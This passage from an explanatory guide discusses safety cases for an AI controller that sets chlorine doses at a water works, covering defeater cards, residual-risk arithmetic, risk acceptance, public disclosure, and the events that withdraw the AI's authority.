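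Some AI researchers would abandon safety cases. Greenblatt argues that they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who discuss this criticism, reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection for a well-run case, but a case meant to be well run can still be done badly, as the Nimrod's was.

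There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Regulators have often introduced them after a disaster, together with other reforms, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms. A direct comparison would need many plants. Suppose 100 plants without safety cases each have 0.01 accidents a year, and safety cases halve that rate at another 100. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be ten in the first group and five in the second, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

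A safety case is worth writing mainly because it lets other people check the reasoning. The works should not count it as another layer of protection.

### Writing down the doubts

Independent review is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but it can fail, as it did with the Nimrod safety case, which had an independent adviser. A useful reviewer has to visit the works and test something, for example by closing a sample valve or sending the PLC a setpoint of 0.7 mg/L. The utility, not the AI's supplier, should choose and pay the reviewer. The utility can also ask the reviewer for the three weakest points in the case, because a review with no objections may mean that the reviewer didn't look hard.

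Writers can also include objections in the safety case itself. The current GSN standard includes notation for counter-arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its writers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also proposes a way to prioritise defeaters.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, provide a form for recording each one. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and organised the card around what, who, when, where, why and how. A card for the algal bloom might read:

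| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | A setpoint of 0.8 mg/L is too low when algae raise the pH |
| Who raised it? | The plant operator, who remembers a bloom nine years ago |
| When did it arise? | In the review before bounded control began |
| Where does it apply? | River water in warm, sunny weather |
| Why does it matter? | It adds 0.025 harmful events a year, and neither protection takes account of pH |
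| How will the works deal with it? | Above a set pH, the PLC takes over and holds 1.2 mg/L |
| What risk remains? | The pH probe may fail |
| What reopens the question? | Two blooms in five years, or a new water source |

If the pH probe fails 1 time in 50, the remaining risk is 0.025 × 1/50 = 0.0005 harmful events a year, which the works has to add to its total. A risk this small looks negligible on its own, but twenty residual doubts that each carry this much risk would use up the entire limit.

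Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested whether they help people write better safety cases. Even so, a card records the reasons for a decision, which a finished argument tends to lose. If the operator retires, the next engineer can still find out why the PLC takes over at high pH and is less likely to remove the rule.

Staff can use live indicators to check the safety case after approval, when its writers have moved on. The works already counts blocked setpoints, compares the analyser with hand samples and tracks the model's forecast errors. Staff need to link each figure to the claim it supports and set a threshold for it in advance. Otherwise, people may explain away each bad month.

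### Who accepts the risk

A named senior manager at the utility should sign the safety case, and that person needs the authority and money to run the works without the AI. The supplier should not accept the risk, because it profits from approval. The engineer who wrote the case should not accept it either, because they would be judging their own argument. If a state has to approve unattended operation, its reviewer should see the whole case, including the remaining doubts.

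Customers bear the risk and usually can't choose another water company, so the town council or the utility's board should approve the stated rate in public. One event in 100 years sounds remote, but the chance that it happens at least once while someone lives in the town for 50 years is:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 50) = 39%

In a region with 100 similar works, about one event would occur each year. A state regulator may therefore want a stricter limit than one town would. Both also need an estimate for the same works under ordinary PLC control to tell whether the AI adds risk or reduces it.

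The utility's website should explain to the public in plain language that an AI chooses the chlorine target, what range it may use, what stops a bad dose and who is responsible. The utility can also publish yearly counts of blocked setpoints, automatic shutdowns and failed protection tests. A rise in blocked setpoints may embarrass the utility, but hiding it would make its later assurances harder to believe. Network diagrams and login details should stay private because they would help an intruder.

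If unsafe water reaches customers, the utility should also tell them whether the AI was in control at the time, even if the AI turns out not to be responsible.

### What ends the AI's authority

The PLC may take over from the AI controller many times a year, for example during a storm, and hand control back the same day. Withdrawing approval, by contrast, means that a claim in the safety case no longer holds, and the AI controller stays off until someone has repaired the case.

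| Event | What stops | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives water outside the limits | AI control | Staff have corrected the cause, and a reviewer accepts the revised case |
| The AI controller gives an unsafe command, even if the PLC blocks it | AI control | Staff understand the error, and the controller has repeated the relevant tests |
| A protection fails a test or a real demand | AI control | Staff have repaired it and recalculated its failure rate |
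| An untested model version writes a setpoint | AI control | Staff know how it got in, and the approved version is running |
| Nobody can explain an unrecorded command | AI control | At least three months in shadow mode without another |
| A night call-out exceeds its time limit | Unattended operation | A repeat drill succeeds, or the town stores more water |
| The date for the yearly review passes | AI control | The manager and reviewer have completed it |

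One unsafe command is enough reason to withdraw approval, even though the case allows 2.8 a year, because the 13-month trial supported that figure only with no unsafe commands. With one failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so supporting the same claim takes 4.7 ÷ 2.8 years, or about 20 months of operation in total. If the developers retrain the model to fix the error, the count starts again. Until there is enough evidence, the AI controller could work in a narrower range while staff are present.

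Any operator on duty should be able to withdraw the AI's authority without asking permission. Only the manager who accepted the risk should restore it, after the reviewer agrees. The PLC can also store the approval's expiry date and reject the AI controller's setpoints after that date, so the works returns to its ordinary control loop if nobody carries out the review.
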